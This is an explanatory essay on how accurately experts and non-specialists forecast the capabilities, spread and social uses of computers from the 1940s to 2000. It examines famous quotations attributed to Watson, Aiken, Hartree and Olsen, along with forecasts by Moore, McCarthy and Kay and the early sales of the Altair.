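# How Well Computer Experts Foresaw the Social Uses of Computers and the Internet

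## What does it mean to foresee a technology's use, and who counts as an expert?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to say in advance what machines will exist, how well they will work, how widely they will spread and what people will do with them. People have made such forecasts about computers from the start. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949), the first book on electronic computers for a general audience, discussed lawnmowers that steer themselves, machine dictation, automatic translation and a system for reading any page of any book by machine. In *We Have Never Been Digital*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh goes through Berkeley's list and finds three peaks of excitement about what computers would do to society, set off by office computing in the 1950s, the microcomputer around 1980 and computer networks in the 1990s. Engineers, executives,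 consultants, journalists and members of the public all made predictions, and enough time has passed to check them.

Checking is harder than it sounds, because a single remark about "the future of computers" can contain several different predictions.

### Three things to predict about a computer

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, or at what speed, size or price. An adoption forecast predicts how many people or firms will have it, and by when. A use forecast predicts what people will do with it.

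Forecasts of a technology's capability, adoption and use are distinct, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another. Friedrich (1983), in *The Computer Moves In*, the article in which *Time* magazine made the computer its "Man of the Year", compared the $487,000 price of ENIAC, an early American computer, with the $77.95 that some discounters then charged for a basic home machine. A reader who projected that fall forward and concluded that computers would be cheap in 2000 would have made a correct capability forecast. If the same reader had also accepted the highest estimate Friedrich reported, 80 million personal computers in use by the end of the century, that adoption forecast would look far too low, since ClickZ's *PC Market Headed for Geographic Shift* gives 162 million in use in the United States alone in 2000. Neither forecast covers what owners would do with their computers.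 In August 2000, 88 percent of the adults who went online at home used e-mail, according to Newburger (2001) in *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States*.

Whether Friedrich's estimate of 80 million was wrong depends on whether it covered homes alone, all American machines or the whole world, which he did not specify. According to the ClickZ figures, 49 percent of American machines, or about 79 million, were in homes. The estimate was therefore nearly exact for American homes, but it was half the true figure for the country and less than a sixth of the 530 million machines in use worldwide.

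A standard definition of technology forecasting leaves out forecasts of use. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something "serving some useful purpose". Diffusion is adoption, most of the other items are capability, and the purpose is taken as given. That causes few problems for a jet engine, but a computer's purpose depends on the program somebody chooses to run, so the purpose is often the uncertain part.

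### The machines, 1945 to 2000

- From the mid-1940s: room-sized computers. ENIAC, built at the University of Pennsylvania, weighed 30 tons and contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, one of which failed every seven minutes on average. On the large machines of the 1950s a user typically handed in a job and came back later for the result, an arrangement known as batch computing.
- Early 1960s: time-sharing. Many people use one large computer at once, each through a terminal, which in those years usually meant an electric typewriter wired to the machine. The computer switches between users quickly enough that each can work with it directly. Sharing also spread the cost of a machine too expensive for one person.
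- 1969: the ARPANET. This US research network, paid for by the Defense Department, let people at one site use computers at another, and the internet grew from it. It stayed small for years. In 1982 it had fewer than 300 host computers, as the Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* notes.
- Mid-1970s onward: the microcomputer, a machine whose processor fits on one silicon chip and which one person can own. Friedrich's figures have sales in the United States and elsewhere climbing from 724,000 personal computers in 1980 to about 2.8 million in 1982.
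- Late 1970s and 1980s: videotex, which sent text pages to a home screen over telephone or cable lines and let the user send requests back. Its one-way cousin, teletext, traveled inside the ordinary television signal. Lauren Weinstein, writing in HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early electronic mailing list, described the British telephone version: 24 lines of 40 characters, arriving at 1,200 baud. At that speed a full screen takes about eight seconds.
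- 1990s: the web, a system of linked pages that anyone on the internet can open. Newburger found somebody using the internet at home in 18 percent of American households in 1997 and in 41.5 percent by August 2000.

### Who did the forecasting

A technical expert is someone who works on designing, building or researching the technology in question. A non-specialist makes forecasts about it without having worked on it. The engineers who built ENIAC are clearly experts and a survey respondent is clearly a non-specialist, but most of the people in between are hard to classify.

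The head of a computer company may never have designed a circuit but knows what customers are ordering, and a forecast from that position is partly a sales plan. Professional futurists make forecasts for a living, a trade whose modern form the National Research Council dates to a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research organization created to assist the Air Force, later developed the Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Futurists soon looked well beyond engineering. Oxenfeldt (1973), in a review of the field, described their subject as the whole of society, including human values, population growth and religion. A futurist writing about computers is therefore often a non-specialist who has collected the opinions of specialists.

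Social scientists started with families, cities and work rather than the technology, but that didn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. In 1946 the sociologist William Ogburn published a study of aviation that traced its likely effects through 21 areas of life and concluded, among other things, that aircraft would slightly reduce the number of births. In the sociologist Daniel Bell's reconstruction, which Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* reproduces, Ogburn reasoned that couples had put off children to afford a car and some would do the same to afford an airplane. The social reasoning is plausible, but it depended on the mistaken forecast that ordinary families would buy airplanes.

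The remaining forecasters are writers and the public. Friedrich was a journalist, and the same article reported a telephone poll of 1,019 registered voters, nearly 80 percent of whom expected home computers to become as commonplace as televisions or dishwashers in the fairly near future. These non-specialists were forecasting adoption, and their timing was vague enough that the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

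J.C.R. Licklider's career shows the limits of these categories. He earned a doctorate in psychology in 1942 and spent years studying hearing. In 1951 he joined an MIT study of air defense as "a token psychologist", a phrase quoted in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003). Robert Rosin, who took Licklider's course in experimental psychology in 1956 and worked in the laboratory, saw no computer there and no sign that anyone used one for the research. Four years later Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a founding paper of interactive computing. Rosin, by then in computing himself, could not imagine how a psychologist had written it, according to a recollection in the IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph C. R. Licklider*.

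According to Kita, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory showed Licklider their newest machines. In 1957 he moved to the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, where he persuaded the firm to buy a digital computer and helped develop an experimental time-sharing system that served two typewriters at first and five later. From 1962 to 1964 Licklider ran the Information Processing Techniques Office, the computing research office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had the largest computer research budget of any federal agency. Of the first nine organizations the office funded in 1963, eight had projects related to time-sharing.

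By the definition above, Licklider was hardly an expert in 1956 but was one by 1960, so whether someone counts as an expert depends on the date. His background in psychology still influenced him, however. While engineering colleagues worked on scheduling algorithms and file systems, he was thinking about a small study of his own working hours, which had shown that routine chores took up nearly all of them. Such knowledge about a user is more directly relevant to forecasting use than knowledge of circuits is. The National Research Council advises choosing experts for demonstrated knowledge "in an area relevant to the forecast". That area is fairly obvious when forecasting the price of a chip, but it is not clear that anybody has the relevant knowledge to forecast what a family will do with the chip.

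Experts also tend to have a stake in the technologies they make forecasts about. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM gives two examples. W.B. Worthington, a business systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft, told colleagues in 1953 that the coming changes would go far beyond those brought by printing and that most firms had to start at once. He then left to work as a consultant on the electronic future. Nicholas Negroponte, head of MIT's Media Lab, predicted in 1995 that cuff links might communicate by low-orbiting satellite. At the time, he was on the board of Motorola, which put billions of dollars into such satellites. A stake does not make a forecast false, but some of what experts said in public was advocacy, and listeners could not always recognize it.

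### Three ways of judging a forecast

A forecast can be judged by whether the thing happened, whether it happened on time, and whether the forecast named what turned out to matter most. A forecast can pass any of these tests and fail the others. The 1982 study *Teletext and Videotex in the United States* tried to describe the American home of 1998, and it passed some tests and failed others. The Institute for the Future, a California research organization, wrote it for the National Science Foundation.

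The study wrongly predicted that videotex and teletext would be widely adopted, but its forecasts of how people would use such services were much more accurate. According to the Pew Research Center's summary, it expected people to use them for messages, information and shopping, to work from home outside office hours, to read news selected to their interests, and to send out a stream of data about their own habits in the process. All of this happened through the internet instead. The study's predictions of regular electronic referenda and the end of the two-party system did not come true.

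Timing is harder to judge, partly because the 1982 news reports differ. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, gives the study's best estimate as close to 40 percent of households able to use teletext by the early 1990s. The New York Times News Service text that a reader copied into HUMAN-NETS Digest gives 40 percent of households with two-way videotex by the end of the century. The study may contain both estimates, or one reporter may have confused them. If the internet counts as videotex, the second estimate is close to the 41.5 percent of households online in August 2000; otherwise it is wrong. Scorers have to decide whether the internet counts before they look at the outcome, because knowing the outcome could influence the decision.

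Computing forecasts were often right about what would happen but wrong about when. John McCarthy, a computer scientist who had worked on time-sharing with Licklider, complained in *Computers and the future* (1982, signed JMC) that the most important fact about the long-predicted computer revolution was that it had not yet occurred or was only just starting. The voters in Friedrich's poll were early too. Only 8.2 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, 15 percent in 1989 and 51 percent in 2000. The share reached 89 percent in 2016, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*.

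Predicting which uses will matter most is the hardest part of foresight, and the hardest to score. The videotex study listed messaging, but a long list will include most uses. The two news accounts highlighted home working, electronic schooling, shopping and politics. Both mentioned peer groups formed electronically, but neither mentioned people simply writing to one another. Among adults online at home in 2000, 88 percent used e-mail, compared with 64 percent who searched for information and 34 percent who did job-related tasks.

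Predictions of unequal access were more accurate. Walton lists it among the problems the study expected, and Weinstein, who was broadly skeptical, warned of a new division between people who could afford online services and those who could not. In 2000, 79 percent of families with incomes of $75,000 or more had home internet access, compared with 19 percent of those with incomes below $25,000.

Which uses seem important also depends on the year in which they are judged. In 1984, 59 percent of adults who used a computer at home said they were learning how to use it, so a judge in that year might have concluded that this was the main use of home computers. Friedrich reported estimates that more than half of home computers were used mainly for video games, but called such games the least significant part of the revolution. Newburger's survey seems to support that view, since only 5 percent of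 adults online at home in 2000 reported using the internet there for games or entertainment. By 2016, the Census Bureau was listing entertainment among the ordinary uses of a computer.

The National Research Council prefers a different standard, under which a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This standard suits clients who have paid for advice, but applying it requires knowing what people would have decided without the forecast. For a remark in a speech or a magazine, there is usually no way to find out.

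### Selection after the fact

Selection after the fact means quoting predictions because of how they turned out. Most popular accounts of expert foresight depend on it. In a typical collection of "clangers" from Caslon Analytics, the film producer Darryl Zanuck expects people to tire of television (a forecast of use), *Popular Mechanics* suggests that future computers may weigh a ton and a half (capability), and Negroponte promises a billion people on the internet by the end of 2000 (adoption). Some of these predictions are too timid and others too bold, and all they have in common is that they now look foolish.

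Caslon Analytics admits that the exercise is "somewhat unfair" and cautions that some famous blunders may not be authentic, including the story that IBM's Thomas Watson foresaw a world market for five computers. Even a genuine quotation with a date and a source can mislead if nobody counts the forecasts that were left out. According to an article excerpt held by the IT History Society, AT&T wildly overestimated demand for its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, and wildly underestimated demand for mobile phones. Someone could therefore pick examples from AT&T alone to argue either that telephone companies overestimate demand for new technology or that they underestimate it.

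Choosing which predictions to quote can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. The Pew Research Center article quotes seven passages from the videotex study that sound familiar today and three that missed or have yet to become common. Seven out of ten is not the study's success rate, because whoever picked these passages from the book-length report in 2014 knew what the internet had become.

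A study of past forecasts should choose which ones to include before checking how they turned out. Schnaars and Carvalho roughly did this in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*. They read the published record from the mid-1940s to 1964 and compared two hypotheses, that forecasters guessed too low and that they guessed too high. A list of bad forecasts cannot decide between these hypotheses, because its compiler has already excluded the forecasts that were about right.

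## Did the first computer builders think a handful of machines would do?

Some did, but the remark people usually quote is poor evidence. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of it. Howard Aiken, who designed an early computer at Harvard, did give a very low number for the United States, though only for one kind of use. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, is the source of the low number for Britain, but we know this only from another man's recollection almost two decades later. The clearest written case is a less famous 1946 statement by the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

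All four predictions are about how widely computers would be adopted, and the three that have any source rest on a prediction about how computers would be used. The people who expected few computers had a definite idea of what computers were for.

### Watson's five computers

The date and the speaker vary between versions. Fred Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, attributes the sentence to Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., and says that the earliest record found for *The Yale Book of Quotations* was in *Facts and Fallacies*, a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. An older version appeared in May 1965, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Watson had at first taken no interest in the new machines and, when the first commercial ones appeared in the early 1950s, had put American demand at five at most. A 1985 San Diego newspaper column dated the remark to 1958, two years after the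 elder Watson's death. By 1986 someone on Usenet, an early discussion network, was signing messages with the 1943 version. Kevin Maney, who published a biography of Watson in 2003, searched for the sentence and did not find it in any of Watson's speeches or documents.

IBM says the number comes from a speech that Watson Jr., then its president, gave to stockholders on April 28, 1953. He told them about the 701, the company's first production computer for scientific calculation. IBM had taken a paper plan of the machine to some 20 organizations that might want one, expecting five orders, and received 18. The machine rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month.

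The speech has a date and a speaker, and it contains the number five, but there is no proof that the famous sentence came from it. The *Spiegel* version makes that origin easier to believe, because it has the right decade and country and ties the number to the first commercial machines. If IBM is right, people retelling the story changed the speaker, moved the date back ten years and turned a guess about one model into a forecast for the whole world. They also left out that demand was more than three times the guess.

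So IBM did underestimate its market, though by much less than in the legend. History of Computer Communications reports that high production costs then forced the company to double the planned rent, and that customers paid it, to Watson Jr.'s "total amazement". Watson Jr.'s 1990 autobiography gives slightly different figures for the first survey of customers: 11 firm orders and 10 likely ones. IBM eventually installed 19 of the machines, including one at its own headquarters.

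Ceruzzi (1983) gives better evidence of how the elder Watson saw computers. In *Bessie*, a chapter of the book *Reckoners*, he writes that Watson committed IBM's engineers to building Aiken's computer even though he saw little future in making scientific machines and expected business data processing to remain IBM's main source of income. Watson's expectation was a good forecast of how computers would be used, since clerical and accounting work overtook scientific calculation as the main job of electronic computers in the mid-1950s. In Ceruzzi's view, Watson and IBM's engineers did not see clearly in 1944 that a machine with completely flexible programming was more than a fancier calculator.

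### Aiken's half dozen

The encyclopedia entry *An Unclear View of the Future* gives the popular version of Aiken's remark, that six electronic digital computers could meet the needs of the entire United States. It dates the remark to 1947 but gives no source.

The historian I. Bernard Cohen, who knew Aiken at Harvard and wrote a biography of him, searched for Aiken's original remark. *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (Cohen, 1998) lists several versions in circulation: a dozen computers for the world, with eight or ten of them in the United States; six; and two or three. Documents confirm that Aiken once said one or two would suffice, fewer than in any of these versions, but he was talking about a special kind of use, not all of the country's computing needs.

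Aiken came closer to the popular wording in 1952, when he said that "originally one thought" half a dozen large computers, "hidden away in research laboratories", would meet all the country's requirements. That opinion was out of date by then. It is unclear from his phrasing whether he had ever shared it, but his remark is good evidence that people around him had.

### Hartree's three machines

The Hartree story comes from Lord Bowden, who took a sales and marketing job at the Manchester electronics firm Ferranti, according to *Bertram Vivian Bowden*, an IEEE Computer Society biography. Bowden needed to know who would buy a computer, so he went to Hartree, who had built England's first differential analyzers (mechanical machines for solving equations) and knew more about using them than anyone else. Aldermary's *Vannevar Bush, Douglas Hartree, Jack Howlett* reproduces an account in which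 Hartree replied that three computers then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need, and that nobody else would need a computer or be able to afford one.

Bowden published this account in *American Scientist* in 1970, and the conversation took place around 1951. The account may be unreliable, because Bowden is the only witness and he went on to sell computers, which made the story better if a leading expert had told him not to. The date also raises doubts, since the Cambridge machine had been running since 1949. *Douglas Hartree*, a page on the website of a society devoted to the British business computer LEO, gives another version, dated 1950 and without a source, in which Hartree allows for one more machine in Scotland.

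Hartree's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with the story. In 1947 the catering firm J. Lyons & Co. sent a team to the United States to find out whether computers could help with its huge load of office work. When Hartree heard of this, he invited the firm to Cambridge to meet him and Maurice Wilkes, who was building the university's computer. He would hardly have done so if he was sure that only three institutions would ever want a computer. Perhaps Bowden made the remark stronger over the years, or perhaps Hartree was speaking only of calculations and did not count payroll work as calculation.

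The 1946 statement needs no such guesswork, because Sir Charles Darwin put it in writing at the time. Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, ran the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where one of Britain's computer projects was under way. He wrote that it was "very possible" that a single machine would be enough for "all the problems that are demanded of it from the whole country".

### Counting the calculations

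Darwin's phrase shows how the pioneers arrived at such numbers. Ceruzzi argues in "An Unforeseen Revolution" (1986) that they pictured the computer as a machine for scientific calculation, so they estimated how many the world needed by counting the calculations that needed doing.

If the amount of calculation to be done was fixed at its existing level, the low numbers were sensible. *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, a description of the machine Bowden had to sell, says that a person with a desk calculator could do about 500 multiplications of ten-digit numbers in a working day, and that the Ferranti computer did about as much in two seconds. Over eight hours, that equals the work of 14,400 people, before allowing for breakdowns and time spent preparing problems. Three such machines would match about 43,000 people, so it would have been hard to find work for a fourth.

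Aiken's career is consistent with this. He wanted a computer because the equations in his physics thesis required more arithmetic than one person could finish. According to Harvard Magazine (1999), he was interested in "makin' numbers" and took no particular pleasure in building tools for others to use. His Harvard machine, the Mark I, began running for the Navy in May 1944. It mainly computed and printed tables of mathematical functions, above all Bessel functions, which engineers use to describe vibrations and radio signals. The first set of tables contained more than 70,000 eighteen-digit numbers and took the equivalent of 45 days to compute.

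Once a table is in print, every engineer with access to a library can use it and nobody has to compute it again, so a country does not need many computers to make tables. Some people doubted even this use. L.J. Comrie, who reviewed the Mark I's work in 1946, observed that teams of people with desk calculators could have produced the same tables, and asked whether the machine opened up any new fields.

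Aiken did not expect one computer design to serve both science and business. In 1956 he said it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as a machine for making out department-store bills. The remark is genuine, and Ceruzzi traces it to a paper Aiken published in Darmstadt that year. Aiken was forecasting what computers would be able to do, and there were technical grounds for his view. Business equipment handled eight to ten digits, with the decimal point fixed for dollars and cents. Aiken had planned for 23 digits because scientific quantities can be very large or very small.

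Lyons, the catering firm, had already built its own computer, LEO, on the model of the scientific machine at Cambridge and was using it for office work. Lavington (1980), in *Early British Computers*, notes that many people then regarded an automatic computer as a scientific oddity, and that this "essentially non-technical catering company" got more than 13 years of continuous service from LEO before switching it off in January 1965.

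Others shared Aiken's doubt. IBM sold the 701 for scientific work and the 702 for business, and only replaced the two lines with a single family of computers, the System/360, in 1964. Fred Brooks, who worked on the System/360, had been Aiken's student.

### What forecasters published up to 1964

Ceruzzi's explanation concerns a small circle of people who built or used the first machines. Schnaars and Carvalho surveyed published forecasts from a wider group, ending in 1964, when the computer was an unquestioned commercial success. They concluded that the experts' failure to foresee how computers would change people's lives was limited to the years before 1950. After that, expectations soared and were "saved only by the fact the sales likewise soared".

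The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarizes Schnaars and Carvalho's findings as three phases: pessimism in the 1940s, wild optimism in the 1950s and realism from 1958. It quotes the study's first paragraph, which opens with Watson's five computers, and its last, which calls that quotation a misleading guide to what experts thought. Schnaars and Carvalho contrast the quotation with Watson Jr.'s remark about twenty years later that there seemed to be no real limit to the industry's growth. Darwin's statement and Aiken's recollection are both evidence of pessimism in the 1940s, so that phase does not depend on the Watson quotation.

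The boundary at 1950 looks too sharp, though. Hartree told Bowden around 1951 that three machines would do, and IBM still expected five orders for the 701 at about the same time. Neither estimate was public when it was made. People who publish forecasts often have something to sell or announce, so the printed record of the early 1950s may well be more hopeful than what people in the business were telling one another. In 1953, for example, after hearing Hartree's estimate, Bowden edited *Faster than Thought*, a book by 24 experts that covered uses in industry and commerce as well as in science.

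Edmund Berkeley, who had worked on office methods in insurance, was already optimistic about computers in 1949, when his book *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* came out. It describes the Harvard Mark I (the computer used to calculate Bessel functions), ENIAC and two other machines. Berkeley expected such machines to take as great a load off people's minds as printing had taken off their writing. Besides the lawnmowers and dictation machines, he imagined an automatic cooker that followed programs on tape, and he asked what he would do when a robot made all his skills worthless. Berkeley and Aiken both knew the Mark I well, so a difference in technical knowledge does not explain why Aiken saw it as a machine for making tables while Berkeley saw a threat to his job. Berkeley's background in an industry that employed many clerks probably mattered.

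Berkeley forecast things that computers would not be able to do for decades. The promises that followed were more immediate, and customers could check them. In 1951 the head of the methods department at Shell Oil wrote that electronic transmission might eliminate paperwork entirely. General Electric bought a Univac, one of the first commercial computers, and announced in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1954 that the machine would pay for itself by spending two hours a day on the payroll of just 5,000 employees. The magazine's editors suggested that historians might see the purchase as the foundation of a second industrial revolution.

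A year later, in the same magazine, Peter Laubach of the Harvard Business School wrote that "too much was promised too fast". He estimated that at most a dozen computers were doing administrative work for American businesses, and that only two or three were in full operation. In an internal analysis of February 1955, IBM counted 99 orders for its large business computers and admitted there was very little experience to show what they were worth to a customer. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the results, when they came, were almost always disappointing: the machines took longer to get running, needed more staff and were less flexible than buyers had expected.

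Companies kept buying computers anyway. Annual shipments of computer hardware rose from about $10 million to $250 million in the first four years of business computing, and by 1958 several thousand computers were installed, including more than 1,100 medium-sized IBM 650s used by businesses. Some of the early orders had little to do with proven usefulness. Delivery took a year or two, IBM gave firms with an order priority for its training courses, and a firm could cancel later.

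The soaring sales that Schnaars and Carvalho describe bore out the optimists' forecasts of adoption, but not the forecasts of what the machines would do in an office. The computers of the late 1950s mostly took over payroll, billing and accounts from punched-card machines, often with the same staff and alongside the old equipment. As late as 1967, a management textbook by Canning and Sisson reported that many organizations regarded data processing as "the old tabulating operation with chromium plating".

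## Did the computer industry miss the home computer?

Many people in the computer industry expected computers, or something like them, to reach the home, but they had trouble saying what a family would do with one. Households had no existing job for a computer, unlike companies in the 1950s, which already had payrolls to run. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted home computers in 1965 but later turned down a proposal to build one because he couldn't see what a family would use it for.

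The usual evidence that the industry missed the home computer is a remark by someone else, and it is weak evidence.

### Ken Olsen's remark

Ken Olsen and several other MIT-trained engineers founded Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1957. By the early 1980s it was the second-largest computer maker, after IBM, mainly because of its minicomputers, which were small enough for a single department or laboratory to buy and share. In 1977 Olsen supposedly told a World Future Society convention in Boston that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home. TechRadar's *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer* presents the line as a quote of the day.

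Like Watson's "five computers", the sentence has no known record from the time. Fred Shapiro looked for one and found nothing from 1977 in *Time*, which many accounts cite, or anywhere else. In *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, O'Toole (2016) traced the wording to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of mistaken predictions. Its compilers, Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, got it from a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee who had wanted the company to sell a personal computer.

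Ahl told the story in more than one way. In a history of the personal computer that a magazine serialized in October 1984, he recalled presenting his plan to DEC's operations committee. The engineers seemed interested and the others were polite, until Olsen said he saw no reason for anyone to want a computer in the home. No one formally rejected the plan, but Ahl knew it would fail without Olsen's support.

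Seven months earlier, Ahl (1984), in *Digital*, had described what may be the same meeting. In this version, Dick Clayton's advanced development group showed the committee two prototypes in May 1974. The committee was divided and left the decision to Olsen, who saw no need for people to have their own machines while they could easily share a PDP-10, DEC's powerful time-sharing computer. Olsen's objection in this account is to people owning computers, with no mention of the home.

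The 1974 version is the most believable of the three. It has a date and names, and the objection makes sense coming from a man who sold time-sharing systems. Olsen may also have said something similar in Boston. Alternatively, Ahl or his interviewers may have mixed up two occasions, since DEC dropped another personal computer prototype in about 1977.

Olsen gave his explanation in January 2000 to Edgar Schein, who was writing a history of DEC. He said it was ridiculous to think he had opposed home computers. He had kept computers at home almost from the start, his wife had played Scrabble on time-sharing machines, and his son, then in sixth grade, had connected MIT's computers to DEC's. He remembered saying that anyone who took food from the refrigerator at night would not want to have to report it to a computer that planned the meals. Snopes concludes that Olsen was rejecting a central computer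 that would run the whole household, from the lights to the menus.

That reading is possible, but Olsen did not tell Schein that the refrigerator remark came from the Boston speech, and he was defending his reputation more than twenty years later. His explanation also does not contradict Ahl's 1974 account. If anything, it supports that account, because people could play Scrabble at home on a time-sharing machine without owning a computer.

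Olsen made a clearer mistake in 1983, when *Business Week* quoted him as saying that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business". He reasoned that users wanted to share files and have several people on one system, which would make the minicomputer more important than ever. O'Toole found the passage in a Google Books extract and had not checked it against the printed page, but it is still much better evidence than the home computer remark because it was published at the time and includes Olsen's reasoning.

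The forecast failed almost at once. Time reported in 1985 that personal computer sales had risen 11 percent in 1984, to 7.5 million, while sales of home computers had fallen 4 percent, to 4.8 million. If the remaining computers went mostly to offices, office sales grew by about half that year. DEC got little of this business. Ahl reports that DEC sold 69,000 personal computers in the first nine months of 1983, and that one analyst thought IBM was outselling it by more than ten to one. Olsen was right, though, that office workers wanted to share files, which they eventually did by connecting their personal computers to one another.

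### Computers or terminals?

Other experts had been predicting computers in the home since the 1960s. Moore (1965) did so in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, the most famous forecast in the industry's history. He predicted that the most economical number of components per chip would rise from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975, and that such chips would lead to "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer", along with automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment.

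This was a good forecast, but Moore did not name any use for a computer at home, and he thought the biggest potential lay in large systems. The omission mattered later, when an Intel engineer suggested building a home computer, long before Apple existed. In his 1994 talk *The Accidental Entrepreneur*, Moore recalled asking what anyone would want it for. The engineer's only example was storing recipes, and Moore pictured his wife Betty at the stove, poking at a computer to find out what to do next. "It seemed ridiculous!" he said. By 1994 he owned several home computers and still sometimes wondered what they were for.

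In a paper for a 1970 conference in Bordeaux, John McCarthy (1972) described many uses for a home terminal with a keyboard and a screen, connected by telephone to a time-shared computer that held books, newspapers, catalogs and airline schedules. People would read on it and pay by the item. Publishing would become so cheap that a high school student who wrote well enough could compete with the *New Yorker*. Readers would get recommendations based on a profile of their interests, and programs would screen out advertising. Shoppers could have a program look for the best deal on a sports car, or check what earlier buyers had thought of a cure for baldness. McCarthy also listed travel reservations, text editing with a spelling checker, personal files and school courses.

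A good display terminal connected by telephone line cost about $10,000 in 1970, and McCarthy expected the price to fall to between $500 and $1,000 by 1975. An ordinary telephone line would take about 20 seconds to send a typed page, which he considered a bit too slow for reading. He estimated that keeping a private copy of one book on a magnetic disk would cost $5 to $10 a month.

When McCarthy added footnotes to the paper in 2000, he wrote that the recommendations, the reservations and the school courses had happened. He also noted that programs that removed advertising had not really arrived, and that terminals had not become cheap as soon as he had expected. These are assessments of his own work, but they are hard to dispute. The paper does not mention games. It covers communicating with other people in half a sentence of the introduction, and its long discussion of uses includes published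 replies to published articles but not private messages.

McCarthy's main mistake was to expect people to subscribe to services through a terminal, when they bought computers instead. He called this his biggest error in *Home Terminals Revisited* (McCarthy, 1987), and later wrote in a footnote, "I did not anticipate the PC."

Alan Kay, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, expected people to own computers. In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972), he described the Dynabook, a notebook-sized portable computer that would weigh less than four pounds and cost no more than a television. His target price was $500. He estimated that the electronics would need 21 chips at about $14 each, or $294, but admitted that this figure had "very little credibility". The flat screen he wanted did not exist yet.

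Kay described the uses in a story. Two nine-year-olds connect their Dynabooks to play a space battle game, and one of them rewrites the program so that the sun's gravity pulls on the ships. She also edits a poem. Her father reads business files on a plane, then tries to copy a racy novel from an airport vending machine without paying. Kay replied to supporters of shared machines that libraries are also very useful, but nobody wants to depend on them for every book. He also argued that terminals linked by radio could handle heavy calculation but not animated graphics.

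So Kay foresaw the portable computer and the games, but he was less successful at guessing which use would matter most. The Dynabook could connect to outside networks, but Kay thought a large part of its use would be the owner's communication "with himself", as with paper and notebooks. The Census Bureau's 2000 survey found that the most common use of the internet at home was writing to other people.

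McCarthy and Olsen both expected homes to have terminals, with the computing done on a shared machine, rather than computers of their own. This was a serious error for a manufacturer, as DEC discovered, but it seems to have done less harm to forecasts of what people would do at home, since nearly everything on McCarthy's list came about, though on machines he had not expected.

McCarthy thought ownership won for commercial reasons. A terminal on a shared computer should have been cheaper, and it spared the user from making backups and managing disks. But a company that sells a computer gets paid whether or not the customer uses it, while a subscription service earns money only from use. People who buy a machine also feel they should learn to use it. McCarthy noticed too that many people enjoy owning equipment for its own sake, as they do with cameras and boats. That enjoyment is, in a way,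 a use that his 1970 paper had missed. In 1987 he and his wife still had terminals at home, connected to a computer at Stanford by a leased line.

The two architectures soon overlapped. According to McCarthy, many home computers served mainly as terminals for central services by 1987. A person reading a web page at home in 2000 was also using a screen to get files from a distant shared machine. Moore had predicted home computers "or at least terminals", and both came into use.

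### The Altair's order book

The Altair 8800, the computer that opened the market, came from MITS, a calculator company in Albuquerque. MITS had begun by selling electronics for model rockets, and competition in calculators had nearly bankrupted it by 1974. Its head, Ed Roberts, designed the Altair as a kit built around Intel's new 8080 chip. It cost about $400 and appeared on the cover of *Popular Electronics* for January 1975.

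Neither Roberts nor Forrest Mims, a MITS co-founder who had left to become a writer, expected many orders. Roberts told Salsberg in an interview for *Will The Real Father Of Personal Computers Please Stand Up* (1984) that he had told his bankers he would sell 800 machines that year, but had really guessed about 200. Mims recalls in *The Kit That Launched the Tech Revolution* (Make:) that Roberts showed him the prototype and asked how many would sell. Mims said a few hundred at most, which disappointed Roberts, who was confident of selling hundreds easily.

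MITS received all the orders it had hoped for within two weeks. O'Reilly's *All Hell Breaks Loose*, an excerpt from the book *Fire in the Valley*, reports that the company went from owing its bank $400,000 to having $250,000 in its account a few weeks later. Roberts told Salsberg that once the Altair began shipping, sales never fell below 1,500 a month. He may have remembered too high a number, since a tally of 2,500 sold by May 1975 and 5,000 by August works out to about 830 a month over that summer. Even so, Roberts had greatly underestimated demand, despite having worked as closely with the machine as anyone. The 5,000 sold by August were already 25 times his private guess, with months left in the year.

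It is hard to see what practical use buyers could have had for the early Altair. It had 256 bytes of memory, enough for about three lines of typed text. It had no keyboard or screen, so the owner entered a program by flipping switches on the front panel and read the result from a row of lights. Roberts later said he was selling to "purists", people who wanted a computer for its own sake. A reader who commented on Mims's article recalled a high school physics club in Alabama that built an Altair and connected it to a teletype from the telephone company.

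But some buyers used the Altair for work. Salsberg recalled Roberts saying over lunch, shortly after the launch, that about 40 percent of the Altairs sold were being used for business. No survey supports that figure, and Roberts had a product to promote, so it may be too high. In the 1984 interview, he again said that many of the purists had used their machines for business.

Despite this success, Pertec, a larger company that bought MITS in 1977, soon decided that the consumer market was too small. It also told Roberts that there was no market for a laptop computer he had designed. Roberts misjudged the market too. When he saw Apple's first circuit boards, he wondered whether the company was "for real" and did not regard the boards as competition.

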